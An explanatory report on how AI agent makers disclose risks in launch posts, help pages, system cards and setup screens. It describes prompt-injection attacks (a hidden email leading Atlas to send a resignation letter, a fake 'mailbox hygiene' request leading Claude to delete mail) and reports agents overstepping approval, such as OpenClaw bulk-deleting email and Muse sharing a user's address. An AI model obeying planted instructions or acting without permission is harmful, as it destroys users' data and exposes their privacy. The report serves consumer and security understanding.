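# Where and how AI products disclose known dangers to users

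## What dangers of AI agents are known, and where can a company tell users about them?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as browsing, sending messages, editing files or buying things, rather than only answering questions. Several large companies now offer agents to the public. Meta launched one called Muse in September 2026. OpenAI has a line of always-on agents called dots and another agent inside its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas. Google has Gemini Spark, which works through the user's Google account and the Chrome browser. All three companies acknowledge in their own documents that their agents can act in ways the user did not want, but they put the acknowledgement in different places. It may appear, for example, beside a button the user has to press or in a technical report that most customers have no reason to open.

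### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

A chatbot replies to a message, and the user can ignore a bad reply. An agent runs the same kind of language model in a loop and can act while the user is not looking, as Grantham-Philips explains in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026), an Associated Press report. Given a task, the model chooses an action, such as opening a page or pressing a button, reads the result, and chooses the next action until the task is over. The agent may already have sent an email or placed an order by the time anyone spots an error.

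The harm an error can do depends on what the agent can access. When Gemini Spark uses the browser on the user's own computer, it can access every site the user can, including those where the user is signed in, according to Google's help page for the product, *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*. Veronica Rivera, who works on security and privacy at Georgia Tech, compared using an agent to handing someone "your keys and a to-do list", and said the risk depends on which keys. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto said in the same Grantham-Philips report that a user can cut off access later but cannot take back what the agent has already read. Google also warns that if a scheduled task runs while the user is offline, the user may be unable to stop an unintended action.

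### The dangers that companies know about

For disclosure, a danger counts as known once the company has tested for it or admitted it in writing, even if the company doesn't know how often it will happen. Google's help page lists three dangers: the agent can make mistakes, hidden instructions can hijack it, and it can pass the user's information to websites. These overlap, since a hijacked agent may well leak data, but only hijacking requires an attacker.

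The hijacking is usually called prompt injection. Instructions hidden in a web page, email or file make an agent act against its user's wishes. This works because the model takes in the user's request and the material it reads as one body of text, with nothing that reliably marks which parts are instructions. George Chalhoub of University College London told Nolan (2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*) that the attack "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions".

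OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes an attack on the company's Atlas agent. OpenAI found it in its own testing, using a language model trained to search for prompt injections that work against the agent. The attacker sends the user an email with a hidden instruction to write a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email and follows the instruction. It sends the resignation to the chief executive and never writes the reply. The user made an ordinary request and did not have to open a suspicious message. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that after a security update, the agent caught this attack and asked the user what to do.

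In the same post, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", an unusually plain admission from a company selling the product. The Decoder objected to the comparison with scams, arguing that people can learn to spot a phishing email, whereas the weakness behind prompt injection lies in the model and only the maker can fix it. The objection seems right about detection, because users cannot spot invisible text on a page, but it goes too far if it implies that they can do nothing. OpenAI advises users to keep the agent logged out where the task allows, give it narrow instructions and check its requests for confirmation. Keeping the agent logged out limits what a successful attack can reach. OpenAI concedes on its standing safety page, *Understanding prompt injections*, that this advice may not prevent every attack.

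The danger has grown in some ways and shrunk in others since that admission. In an earlier post, *Understanding prompt injections* (November 2025), OpenAI wrote that it had not yet seen attackers adopt the technique in significant numbers. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that by July 2026 the security firm Zscaler had found real websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Meanwhile, the models became much harder to hijack. The programmer Simon Willison described a test in June 2026 in which 6,000 attempts failed to get a secret out of an email agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Willison still advised against any deployment where a successful injection could do irreversible damage. Even a small residual risk, meaning the risk left after the maker's safeguards are in place, may still matter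 to a user with a bank account open in another tab.

The best-known case of an agent's own mistake involves OpenClaw, an open-source agent. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected it to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval before acting, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so big that the session exceeded the amount of text the model can hold at once. The software compressed the earlier part of the session to make room, a step known as compaction, and the compressed version left out her instruction to wait. The agent started deleting email in bulk. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

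Accounts differ on the damage. Windows Central reports hundreds of deleted emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* says the agent deleted files from Yue's Mac, which does not match her own posts about her inbox. The whole story comes from those posts and her screenshots, and nobody has independently confirmed her explanation of how it happened. Yue called it a "rookie mistake". Ahmed (2026) noted in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that the first sentence on OpenClaw's website began "Clears your inbox".

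Meta concedes the same kind of danger in its own agent, Muse. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop, send emails* quotes the company's statement at launch that Muse "can and will still make mistakes".

An agent can disclose private data without an attack or a technical malfunction. In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse agreed to a sale and gave the buyer his home address. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, also without his knowledge. Grantham-Philips reports that Robb later learned the disclosure resulted from the "always allow" permissions he had granted when he first gave Muse access to his Marketplace profile, where he kept his pickup address. He had assumed that the agent would still check with him first.

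*SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) tested systematically whether shopping agents leak irrelevant personal information about their users. The researchers wrote 180 tasks in which the user's emails or chats mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones, and ran them on the live Amazon and eBay sites with two agent programs and three OpenAI models, for 1,080 runs in all. In one example, a user wants cheap glucose test strips. The user's diabetes is relevant to the purchase, but the agent also knows about the user's divorce. It can reveal the divorce by typing it into the search bar, or by clicking on a filter or product that implies it. Leaks through clicks and scrolling outnumbered leaks through typed text by five to one. Telling the agent to be discreet did not solve the problem and sometimes made it worse. Removing the irrelevant facts beforehand raised task success by up to 17.9%.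 The rates are a poor guide to products on sale today, because the models date from 2024 and 2025, another language model counted the leaks, and the researchers deliberately added personal details to the prompts. But the study does show that an agent can leak personal information without an attacker, and through clicks and scrolling that its user is unlikely to watch.

Companies also learn of such dangers before release. Reuters reported that an employee testing Meta's Muse said it had bypassed safeguards and exposed personal iCloud photos (cited in Tom's Guide, *Meta just launched an AI that can actually run your life online*). Meta replied that it had since done enough security work to launch, but acknowledged that mistakes were still possible.

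### Where a company can tell users

A company can tell users about a known danger in seven main places. The table lists them in order of how likely users are to see them, with the most likely first.

| Place | When a user meets it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | In the middle of a task, which waits for an answer | Anyone whose agent reaches a sensitive step |
| Settings label | When turning a feature on or changing it | Users who open that menu |
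| Onboarding screen | Once, before first use | Every new user, at whatever speed |
| Launch post | Before trying the product, if ever | Reporters, enthusiasts, prospective buyers |
| Help page | When stuck, or after something has gone wrong | Users with a question |
| System card | Rarely | Researchers, security staff, specialist reporters |
| Terms of service | At sign-up, then in a dispute | Mostly lawyers, regulators and courts |

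The order is based on where each text appears as someone uses the product, and parts of it are arguable. Every new user goes through onboarding (the screens shown before first use), while many people never open a settings menu. But onboarding happens only once, whereas a label such as OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" stays next to the switch that turns the feature on.

An approval prompt lets the user allow or refuse a particular action before the agent takes it. Muse has a separate system, Sentinel, which allows an action, blocks it or sends it to the user. This is more reliable than Yue's typed instruction, which was just text that the model could lose. But a prompt may describe the action without mentioning the risk. People who get many prompts may also approve them by reflex, as Meta's executives acknowledged to Axios. A user who picks "always allow" no longer sees some later prompts, or any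 explanations they might have included.

A pre-release onboarding screen for Gemini Spark, which Android Authority described in May 2026, warned bluntly that the agent could in some situations share sensitive information or make purchases without asking. Google's help page gives much more detail and describes what a hidden instruction might make the agent do, such as posting private information from the user's emails on a public website. That passage comes after the usage limits and the directions for creating tasks, deleting data and turning the feature off.

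Developers tend to publish test figures in a system card, a technical report that accompanies a model or product and describes its safety tests and known weaknesses. In August 2026 OpenAI added prompt-injection results to the card for its model GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) noted that attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often than attacks typed into the chat. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI added an appendix with information about dots, a consumer product, to the card for its model GPT-6 Astra.

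News coverage can bring a statement to more people than would see it where it was published. OpenAI's December admission appeared in a long post about automated security testing, and Nolan reported it in *Fortune* the next day. A statement in any of the seven places still won't reliably reach people who don't use the agent. Rivera pointed out that an agent that reads a user's inbox also reads what friends and family wrote. Those people have seen no prompt and accepted no terms.

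### Disclosure, warning and consent

Disclosure means making information about a danger available, whether or not anyone reads it. A warning is meant to make a person notice a danger and act differently. Informed consent is agreement that a competent person gives voluntarily after learning and understanding the relevant facts. In its November 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that it educates users about risks "so users can make informed decisions". Its example was the text that appears when someone connects ChatGPT to another app, which covers what data the connection may expose and what could go wrong. That text is a disclosure, and it has a fair chance of working as a warning because users see it when they are deciding whether to connect the app. Whether their decision is informed depends on what they understood from the text.

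Disclosure, warning and consent each need a different kind of evidence. Checking a disclosure means reading the company's documents to see whether the statement is there, accurate and possible to find. Checking a warning requires watching people use the product. Consent depends on what a person believed they were agreeing to and whether they were free to refuse.

Meta's help page vaguely discloses the danger, stating that Muse can "make mistakes or take unexpected actions". Grantham-Philips does not report whether any screen warned Robb that "always allow" covered his address. Robb did agree to something, but he misunderstood the one point that later mattered.

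Users and companies sometimes disagree about whether the user gave an agent permission. Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, reported that Muse had watched the notifications on his Mac, including private messages, without his permission. Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the integration is "entirely opt-in" and needs two separate permissions, but Aten maintains that he gave neither. In October 2026, Apple announced new controls for the Mac because, it said, agents were accessing mail, messages and browsing history without users' "full knowledge and understanding".

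## What do companies say about risk when they launch an agent?

Companies write launch posts to win customers, and any admission of danger has to compete with the sales pitch. Four posts from July 2025 to September 2026 show how differently companies handle this. OpenAI published *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) and, three months later, *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025). Between the two, Anthropic published *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025), about an extension, first called Claude for Chrome, that lets Anthropic's Claude models operate the Chrome browser. The most recent post is Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). The table covers only the launch posts, not what the companies published elsewhere.

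| | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | ChatGPT Atlas, October 2025 | Muse, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger in plain words | Prompt injection, mistakes | Prompt injection | Hidden instructions, mistakes | None |
| Severity | Leaked data, harmful actions on logged-in sites | Deleted files, stolen data, financial transactions | Stolen data, unintended actions | None |
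| Measured rate | None | 23.6% without safeguards, 11.2% with them | None | None |
| Advice to the user | Disconnect apps a task does not need | Start with trusted sites, avoid financial, legal and medical ones | Use logged-out mode, watch the agent | Choose which apps to connect |
| Place in the post | After the benchmarks and directions for use | From the line under the title onward | Near the end | Only in a linked document |

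### OpenAI's executives gave blunter advice than its posts

At launch, ChatGPT agent could browse the web, run code and read the user's data through connectors, which are links to apps such as Gmail. OpenAI described the risks under the heading "Novel capabilities, novel risks". It explained prompt injection with an example in which text hidden in a web page tricks the agent into sending private data from a connector to the attacker. It added that a successful attack can do more harm because the agent can act directly.

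That passage describes the danger fairly but gives no idea of how likely an attack is to work. The post does include the agent's score on a web-browsing test (68.9%) and an appendix of results for editing spreadsheets. For more on safety, it refers readers to the system card. Near the top, OpenAI assures users that "you're always in control", but the risks appear only after the product's history, its uses, its benchmark scores and the directions for turning it on. A limitations section at the end has one sentence about the agent making mistakes, and most of the rest is about the formatting of slideshows.

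Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave stricter advice on X the same day. He wrote that he would describe the agent to his own family as experimental and "not something I'd yet use for high-stakes uses" or with a lot of personal information. He said it was riskier to tell the agent to deal with the night's emails without asking any questions, because a malicious email could trick it into leaking data. In the launch post, OpenAI left users to "weigh these tradeoffs" and suggested disabling connectors they didn't need. It also gave summarizing the day's inbox as an example of what connectors were for. OpenAI disclosed the danger in that post but didn't mention that its chief executive wouldn't yet use the agent for high-stakes work.

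In October OpenAI added the agent to Atlas, a browser it has since deprecated. The July version worked on a separate virtual computer and could use an account on a site only after the user logged in there. In Atlas it worked in the user's own browser and had access to sites where the user was already signed in. OpenAI acknowledged that this created new risks and listed limits it had imposed. The agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or reach other programs on the computer. On some sensitive sites, such as bank sites, it would pause to make sure the user was watching.

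OpenAI then conceded that the agent's capabilities "still carry risk" and that its safeguards "will not stop every attack that emerges". The wording is plain, arguably plainer than in July, because OpenAI wrote of "hidden malicious instructions" instead of using the technical term. But the warning comes near the end of the post, long after OpenAI invited new users to import their saved passwords and browsing history. Saved passwords make it easier to stay signed in to many sites, which is where, according to the post, the danger of data theft lies.

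To describe its testing, OpenAI pointed to the system card for the July agent. Simon Willison, the programmer who later described the email-agent test, wrote that the Atlas post "mostly punted" on prompt injection, his biggest question about the product. His complaint is reasonable, since the card was three months older than Atlas and covered an agent that ran on its own computer. Willison also wrote that the main defense seemed to be "expecting the user to carefully watch" the agent at all times. That criticism is less fair, because the ban on downloads and the logged-out mode work whether or not anyone is watching. However, they only limit the damage from a hijacking and don't make one less likely.

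Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025) reported that OpenAI was trying at launch to make people understand the greater risks, especially in agent mode. The next day Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, posted a long explanation on X, which Willison acknowledged was exactly what he had asked for. Stuckey called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" and expected attackers to put significant time and resources into it. He recommended logged-out mode whenever a task did not require the user's accounts. He thought logged-in mode was best suited to narrow tasks on very trusted sites. For example, he said that filling a shopping cart is generally safer than a broad request to review emails and do whatever they require.

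Stuckey also gave no failure rate, but he told users which tasks were riskier, which is easier to act on than advice to weigh tradeoffs. As in July, though, the most useful advice appeared on an executive's social media account, where a person who downloaded Atlas from OpenAI's website had no particular reason to look.

### Meta sold Muse on its security

OpenAI's posts put the risks after the pitch, while Meta's launch post for Muse makes security a large part of the pitch. Under the heading "Built to be Private, Safe, and Secure", Meta listed protections "that no other agent provides". Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from others on the same hardware. Sentinel must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Muse can use passwords without seeing them, and it checks with the user before sending an email or making a purchase.

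These safeguards are real, and some are stronger than relying on the model to behave well. But Meta did not say what they guard against, and its post does not mention hidden instructions or mistakes. Meta came closest to telling users that something could go wrong in the passage on shopping, where it mentioned free coverage for damaged or lost goods, price drops and returns. The free returns might help someone whose agent bought the wrong thing, though Meta did not present them that way.

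Meta disclosed another limit of the design only indirectly, in a promise about a future version. It wrote that a "Confidential VM", due later in the year, would encrypt everything with a key that only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it". This implies that Meta can access the present version. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its 'secure by design' personal AI agent Muse* (2026) stated this directly, citing Meta vice president David Singleton, who had told *Wired* that the company's policies forbid looking inside users' machines but that it was technically possible.

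Meta admitted the weakness in a second document, *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), which it published the same day and linked from the top of the launch post as "a deeper look" at Muse's design and safety. The page gives its reading time as 20 minutes. In it, Tarek Sheasha, a vice president at Meta's AI division, recalled that Meta's own staff had given Muse their inboxes and calendars and let it run unattended, "which didn't always work out as planned". He wrote that any agent of this kind will make mistakes and will sometimes come under attack through the data it reads. Meta therefore assumed in its design that the agent might already be under attack, and tried to limit the damage. The admission that Engadget quoted at launch comes from this passage.

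The passage is as frank as anything in OpenAI's posts, and it comes in the fourth paragraph. Sheasha expected the safety systems to make mistakes "much less frequent" and much less damaging, but didn't say how frequent they would otherwise be.

Meta opened a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, with awards of up to $300,000. A successful prompt injection that affects a single user can earn up to $130,000. These amounts suggest that Meta believes such attacks are possible, but they don't show how often attacks succeed. A high bounty may mean that the company considers the flaw rare, very harmful, or both, and it may also serve as advertising.

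The page setting out the bounty's terms states the severity of the risk more clearly than the launch post. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) quotes Meta's explanation on that page that the agent has access to the user's "most sensitive data" and can act on the user's behalf, so Meta treats a breach of the agent's boundary as "a first-class security risk". Meta wrote this explanation for security researchers and gave customers the list of protections.

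Before the launch, Meta also had results from prompt injection tests on Muse Spark, the language model that powers Muse. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (April 2026) says that the first version, like many rival models, was "susceptible" to prompt injection when working as an agent. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, from July, has results from further tests of this kind. Meta announced version 1.3 in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) six days before Muse came out, so the April finding may overstate the weakness of the product people received. Even so, Meta knew enough about the problem that it could have mentioned it in the launch post.

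Koebler, citing an anonymous Meta employee and internal documents, reports a different weakness, in the virtual machines themselves. Shortly before launch, Meta engineers found several flaws, at least one of which could have let a Muse user break out of a virtual machine and reach sensitive internal databases. Three Meta executives wrote in an internal post that repairs began on 27 August and took a "handful of weeks and weekends". Muse came out on 8 September, so some repairs probably continued after the launch. The employee described "half-baked protections" and said many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. That prediction comes from one person, and Koebler notes that a security push before a major launch is not unusual.

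Meta had a good reason not to describe these flaws in its launch post, because attackers could read it too. But it could have said that isolation can fail without revealing anything useful to them. Instead, Meta wrote without qualification that each user's machine was "contained so no one else's agent can reach it", when its engineers had just been dealing with what the executives called a "sudden spike" in reported escapes. Less than three weeks after the launch, *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle, reported that Meta was adding a clearer safety warning inside Muse after an outside researcher found another flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine.

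### Anthropic published rates, but they do not form a series

Anthropic was the only one of the three companies to put a failure rate in a launch post. It published an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that made the agent do what the attacker wanted. Across 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, the rate was 23.6% without safeguards and 11.2% with them. Anthropic opened the pilot to 1,000 subscribers from a waiting list and asked for participants whose setups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive.

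In one attack that succeeded before the new safeguards, an email posing as a message from the user's employer asked for emails to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and claimed that no further confirmation was necessary. Claude deleted the user's emails without checking. With the new safeguards, Claude recognized the message as a likely phishing attempt and left the inbox alone.

Anthropic ran all these tests in "autonomous mode", an experimental setting in which Claude asks for far fewer approvals. Outside that mode, Claude asked before publishing, making a purchase or sharing personal data, so pilot users would often have had a chance to refuse. The 11.2% is therefore probably higher than the rate most of them faced, although users can approve harmful actions too. Anthropic also did not explain in its post how it counted results. No whole number of cases out of 123 comes to 11.2%, so it presumably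 ran some cases more than once. It also reported a fall from 35.7% to zero on four kinds of browser-specific attack, but did not say how many attempts it made. Anthropic had designed safeguards with those attacks in mind, which makes the zero less surprising.

Anthropic later published three more sets of figures. The first came in November 2025, when it opened the extension to all Max subscribers, and the second came in 2026 with *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. The third is on its current help page, *Use Claude in Chrome safely*.

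| Published | Attacks used | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, August 2025 | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | Not named | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Update, November 2025 | Program that adapts its attacks, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| General release, 2026 | Stronger attacks from professional testers | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% with the best safeguards of November 2025 |
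| General release, 2026 | Same as above | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
| General release, 2026 | Same as above | Fable 5 | Not given | 0.3% |
| Current help page | Known effective techniques in combination | Opus 4.8 | Not given | Under 0.08% |

Both the product and the attacks changed between the tests in the last column, where the figures fall from 11.2% to almost nothing. In August, Anthropic used a set of test cases. In November, it used a program that tries many known techniques and combines them, with 100 attempts in each test environment. The difference between 11.2% and 1.4% therefore reflects both better defenses and a different test.

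Anthropic dealt with this in November by also running the pilot's safeguards through the new test. For the model Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded 13.8% of the time without safeguards, 10.7% with the old ones and 2.0% with the new ones. This is the best evidence of improvement in the record, because the success rate fell by four-fifths from the old safeguards to the new ones while the model and the attacks stayed the same. The old safeguards look weaker here than in the August test, where they halved the success rate. In the new test they cut it by less than a quarter for Sonnet 4 and barely changed it for Opus 4.5 (8.0% against 7.6%).

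At the general release, Anthropic reported that attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time against Opus 4.5 on a new, harder test, with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025. In that month, it had reported 1.4% for the same model. The rate rose because Anthropic had found better attacks, not because the model had become worse. Anthropic retired the older test, which it dates to the pilot, because by 2026 none of the attacks in it succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without the extra safeguards.

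The November and 2026 rates can't be compared directly because the test changed. Anthropic says it now lets the models reason at length before acting, which it did not do in November, and has replaced the model that grades the results. The new grading includes a manual review of successful attacks and produces fewer false alarms. Both sets of rates count only the attacks that reached the model, since an agent sometimes finishes its task without opening the page that contains the hidden text. None of these rates measures a user's chance of harm, which also depends on how often the agent encounters an attack.

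The help page has a smaller problem of the same kind. Its figure of "less than 0.08%" and the release post's 0.3% seem to come from different tests, but a user who compares them might conclude that Fable 5 is less safe than the older Opus 4.8. The help page describes a test that combines known effective techniques, which resembles the November 2025 test rather than the harder one Anthropic used for the release. It doesn't mention the harder test.

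The later safeguards seem much better. On the harder test, the success rate of attacks against Opus 5 fell from 3.8% to zero after Anthropic added its detectors for suspicious content and a classifier (a separate model that checks each action against the user's request). Anthropic reviewed the few successful attacks against Fable 5 by hand and found that all involved low-severity scenarios.

### Anthropic's wording and advice changed with the numbers

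As the rates fell, Anthropic described the danger more mildly in its announcements. In August 2025 it wrote that "some vulnerabilities remain to be fixed" before a general release. In November it called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" and said even a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk". In the general release post, it wrote that it had tested the safeguards to ensure the product "is safe to use for browser-based work" and called prompt injection "a moving target".

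Anthropic also moved its practical advice. It ended the pilot post by recommending that people use trusted sites and avoid those with financial, legal, medical or other sensitive information. The general release post has no such advice for individual users. It only explains how to install the product and notes that they can go back to approving actions themselves. Anthropic now keeps its warnings on the help page, where it tells users that "The risk is not zero" and that a successful attack could steal their data.

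The help page is stricter than the announcement about ordinary uses. Anthropic promotes the extension for internal dashboards and vendor portals, using the logins a worker already has. On the help page, it strongly advises against using the extension on work accounts with sensitive company data, or on sites containing other people's personal information. Taken literally, the warning about personal information applies to almost any email inbox, yet Anthropic had said in the pilot post that its own staff used the extension to draft email replies.

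The product became more permissive over the same period. During the pilot, Anthropic blocked Claude from financial sites, but Claude now asks for permission before opening them. Letting Claude work without approval for each action was once an experimental mode, and Willison (2025) noted that Anthropic did not recommend it. It is now the default in the newer version of the extension's side panel. The recent rates are therefore more relevant to users than the early ones, because Anthropic now measures something close to the way the product normally runs. Users also depend more on the classifier for protection and less on their own judgment.

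### Do the rates show candor or a premature release?

Willison saw the August figures as a reason not to release the product. He called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and found it hard to imagine that such agents could be a good idea without protection that works every time. Security specialists often reason this way because an attacker can keep trying variations with little effort and needs to succeed only once. By this reasoning, even 1.4% is a poor result, and publishing it doesn't make the product safer.

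Others can reasonably see the same figures as unusually candid. OpenAI had put a comparable agent on sale a month earlier without giving a rate in its launch post, so critics had no figure to call catastrophic. Customers can't judge an agent's safety from a missing number. If the company that publishes a rate gets worse press than companies that don't, its competitors will learn to leave theirs in a technical report.

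There is little to criticize in Anthropic's conduct in August, when it used the results as a reason to keep the pilot small and told readers that the product was not ready for everyone. The following months are easier to criticize, because Anthropic had said it wanted the rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release but never named a rate that would be low enough. On 24 November 2025 it opened the extension to all Max subscribers, though it described the remaining risk as meaningful. On 18 December it extended access to every paid plan, in a notice that gave no new rate. Without a threshold set in advance, outsiders can't tell whether the product had met Anthropic's standard or Anthropic had relaxed it.

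The later finding of 16.7% further supports the critics, because it suggests that skilled attackers could have hijacked the November product far more often than its customers had reason to think. In Anthropic's defense, few attackers may have been trying, as OpenAI had observed that same month. A high success rate in a laboratory can go with little actual harm while few attackers are trying, but the company does not control how long that will be the case.

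Anthropic's candor was limited too. Each of its announcements paired a rate with an improvement, and it published the 16.7% figure only when it had a much better result to set beside it. Customers in November 2025 could not have known that figure, and Anthropic may not have known it either if the harder test did not yet exist. Still, Anthropic published a result that made its earlier product look bad, which neither OpenAI nor Meta did in the launch posts compared here.

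Whether a release came too early depends on who gets the product and what they connect to it, as well as on its failure rate. Anthropic disclosed its agent's 11.2% failure rate to 1,000 volunteers and asked them to keep the agent away from sensitive sites. Meta offered Muse free across the United States, encouraged people to connect their email, and gave no failure rate in its launch post.

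## Where do warnings appear inside the product?

People who install an agent without reading its launch post learn about its dangers from the product's screens, if at all. Setup is a good time to warn them because the company can require a response before setup continues.

### Windows 11 has an off switch and a support page

In November 2025, Microsoft began releasing an experimental feature called agent workspace to people who test early versions of Windows 11. It gives an AI agent its own user account and desktop session, so the agent can work in the background while the person uses the computer. Microsoft built it for agents such as Copilot Actions, which clicks, types and scrolls in the user's apps.

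Microsoft left the feature off by default, and people are unlikely to turn it on by accident. According to the company's support page, *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), someone with an administrator account has to open Settings, then System, then AI Components, and select "Experimental agentic features".

On the settings screen, the administrator sees the word "experimental" and, after selecting the setting, a dialog. The word shows that the feature is unfinished, but not that a document might hijack the agent. Microsoft's full explanation is on the support page, which describes "cross-prompt injection", Microsoft's name for prompt injection through a document or an app's screen, and lists data theft and malware installation as possible results. News coverage brought this explanation to people who had never opened the settings menu. Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent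 warning to Windows 11 users* and Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's new agentic AI features introduce new security risks introduced by AI* both quoted the passage on malware.

Microsoft's warning may not reach the person at risk, because an administrator who turns the setting on does so for every account on the computer. On a family computer, a parent might see the dialog, but a teenager might later give an agent a malicious file.

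Microsoft later fixed part of this problem. In *Securing AI agents on Windows* (October 2025), Microsoft had promised that an agent would get only the resources the user explicitly allowed. In the November preview, turning on the setting counted as permission. An agent that needed files could then read and change anything in six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In test versions from December, Windows asks for consent by default when an agent needs access to those files. That request should reach the person using the agent, even if someone else turned the feature on.

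The user can answer "Allow Always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow", and the choice covers all six folders together. Someone who wants help sorting photos therefore also gives the agent access to any tax records they keep in Documents. Microsoft says it wants users to approve every agent request for their data and every action, but anyone who picks "Allow Always" stops approving the file requests. In October, Microsoft said only that Copilot Actions "may request additional user approval" for sensitive actions.

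Copilot Actions has made an existing Windows warning misleading. A user who tries to shut down the computer while the agent is working may see "Someone else is still using this PC", presumably because the agent has its own account. Microsoft lists this as a known issue, but a user who didn't know that could reasonably suspect an intruder.

### OpenClaw asks for one acknowledgment

OpenClaw, the agent that Summer Yue lost control of in her inbox, has a more forceful setup warning. According to OpenClaw's *Onboarding reference*, the setup program asks users on the first run to confirm that they understand agents are powerful and full system access is risky. Anyone who declines can't continue. The program records when the user accepted and doesn't ask again.

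An update to OpenClaw's docs and setup code contains a notice headed "Security warning — please read". It describes OpenClaw as a hobby project in beta that can read files and run actions, and warns that "a bad prompt can trick it into doing unsafe things." It also warns people who are not comfortable with security hardening and access control not to run OpenClaw, and the preselected answer is no. The notice is blunter than the launch posts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and users see it before they have connected anything. However, the danger it describes is hijacking, which is not what went wrong for Yue.

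In the same update, OpenClaw changed the question at the end. Users had been asked to agree to "I understand this is powerful and inherently risky." They are now asked to agree that OpenClaw is "personal-by-default" and that shared use "requires lock-down". The change makes sense for teams, because anyone who can message a shared agent can use its powers. But someone who installs OpenClaw alone can now say yes without having to accept that it is risky for them too. The reference page still describes the question in words closer to the old version, so OpenClaw may have changed it again.

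People can install OpenClaw without answering the question if a script runs the setup automatically. OpenClaw's *CLI automation* explains that the script must include the option "--accept-risk", which OpenClaw treats as the acknowledgment. The person who writes the script accepts the risk, but someone else may use the agent. Someone who copies the command from a tutorial may also accept the risk without reading the warning.

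The Mac app has also moved its notice. In early 2026, the first screen was a welcome with a security notice, according to a copy of OpenClaw's *Onboarding (macOS app)*. The November 2026 version of the page describes an automatic setup that starts the software, connects an AI model and tests it. The page lists the security notice only under manual setup, which users reach by choosing it or when the automatic setup fails. The automatic setup may still show a warning later, but the page does not list one among its steps.

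At a hands-on event, the chipmaker NVIDIA gave stricter advice than OpenClaw's setup program gives. It told participants to create dedicated test accounts with minimal permissions, and to remove OpenClaw and revoke all its access afterward. It also had them accept sole responsibility for any accounts and data they connected. The advice is sound for a demonstration, but a person who follows it can't use OpenClaw to clear a real inbox, the use its website listed first.

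### OpenAI labels risky features in the settings

In February 2026, OpenAI began to label some features in ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and the coding agent Codex "Elevated Risk". OpenAI had previously given guidance in different forms for different features, and *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) presents the label as a way to make that guidance consistent. The label comes with an icon of an exclamation mark inside a shield and usually a "Learn more" link.

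OpenAI said the label would apply to "a short list of existing capabilities" but did not publish the list in the announcement or on its help page. The only example it explains is internet access for Codex. A developer can let Codex go online to look up documentation, for example, but this also exposes it to prompt injection. The developer can restrict Codex to chosen websites and certain kinds of request on the settings screen. The label appears beside these controls, with an explanation of what changes when Codex goes online, what could go wrong and when the access is appropriate.

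This is a good place for a warning because the developer reads it while making the decision and can reduce the danger on the same screen without giving up the feature. The Windows administrator, by contrast, has to open a web page to read Microsoft's full explanation. In the November preview, the administrator could limit access to the six folders only by turning everything off.

OpenAI's help page *Elevated Risk labels* defines the label as marking risks that "aren't yet fully addressed by the industry's safety and security mitigations". Prompt injection is the most common of these risks. OpenAI openly acknowledges the weakness but attributes it to the whole industry, and users can't tell from the definition how often OpenAI's own product fails. The label also has only one level, so a feature that just misses OpenAI's standard looks the same as one that misses it badly.

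OpenAI wrote in February that it will remove the label from a feature once it decides that security advances have "sufficiently mitigated those risks for general use". It did not name a test or failure rate for making that decision, so outsiders have no threshold to check it against. They also have no threshold for checking Anthropic's decision to release its Chrome extension more widely.

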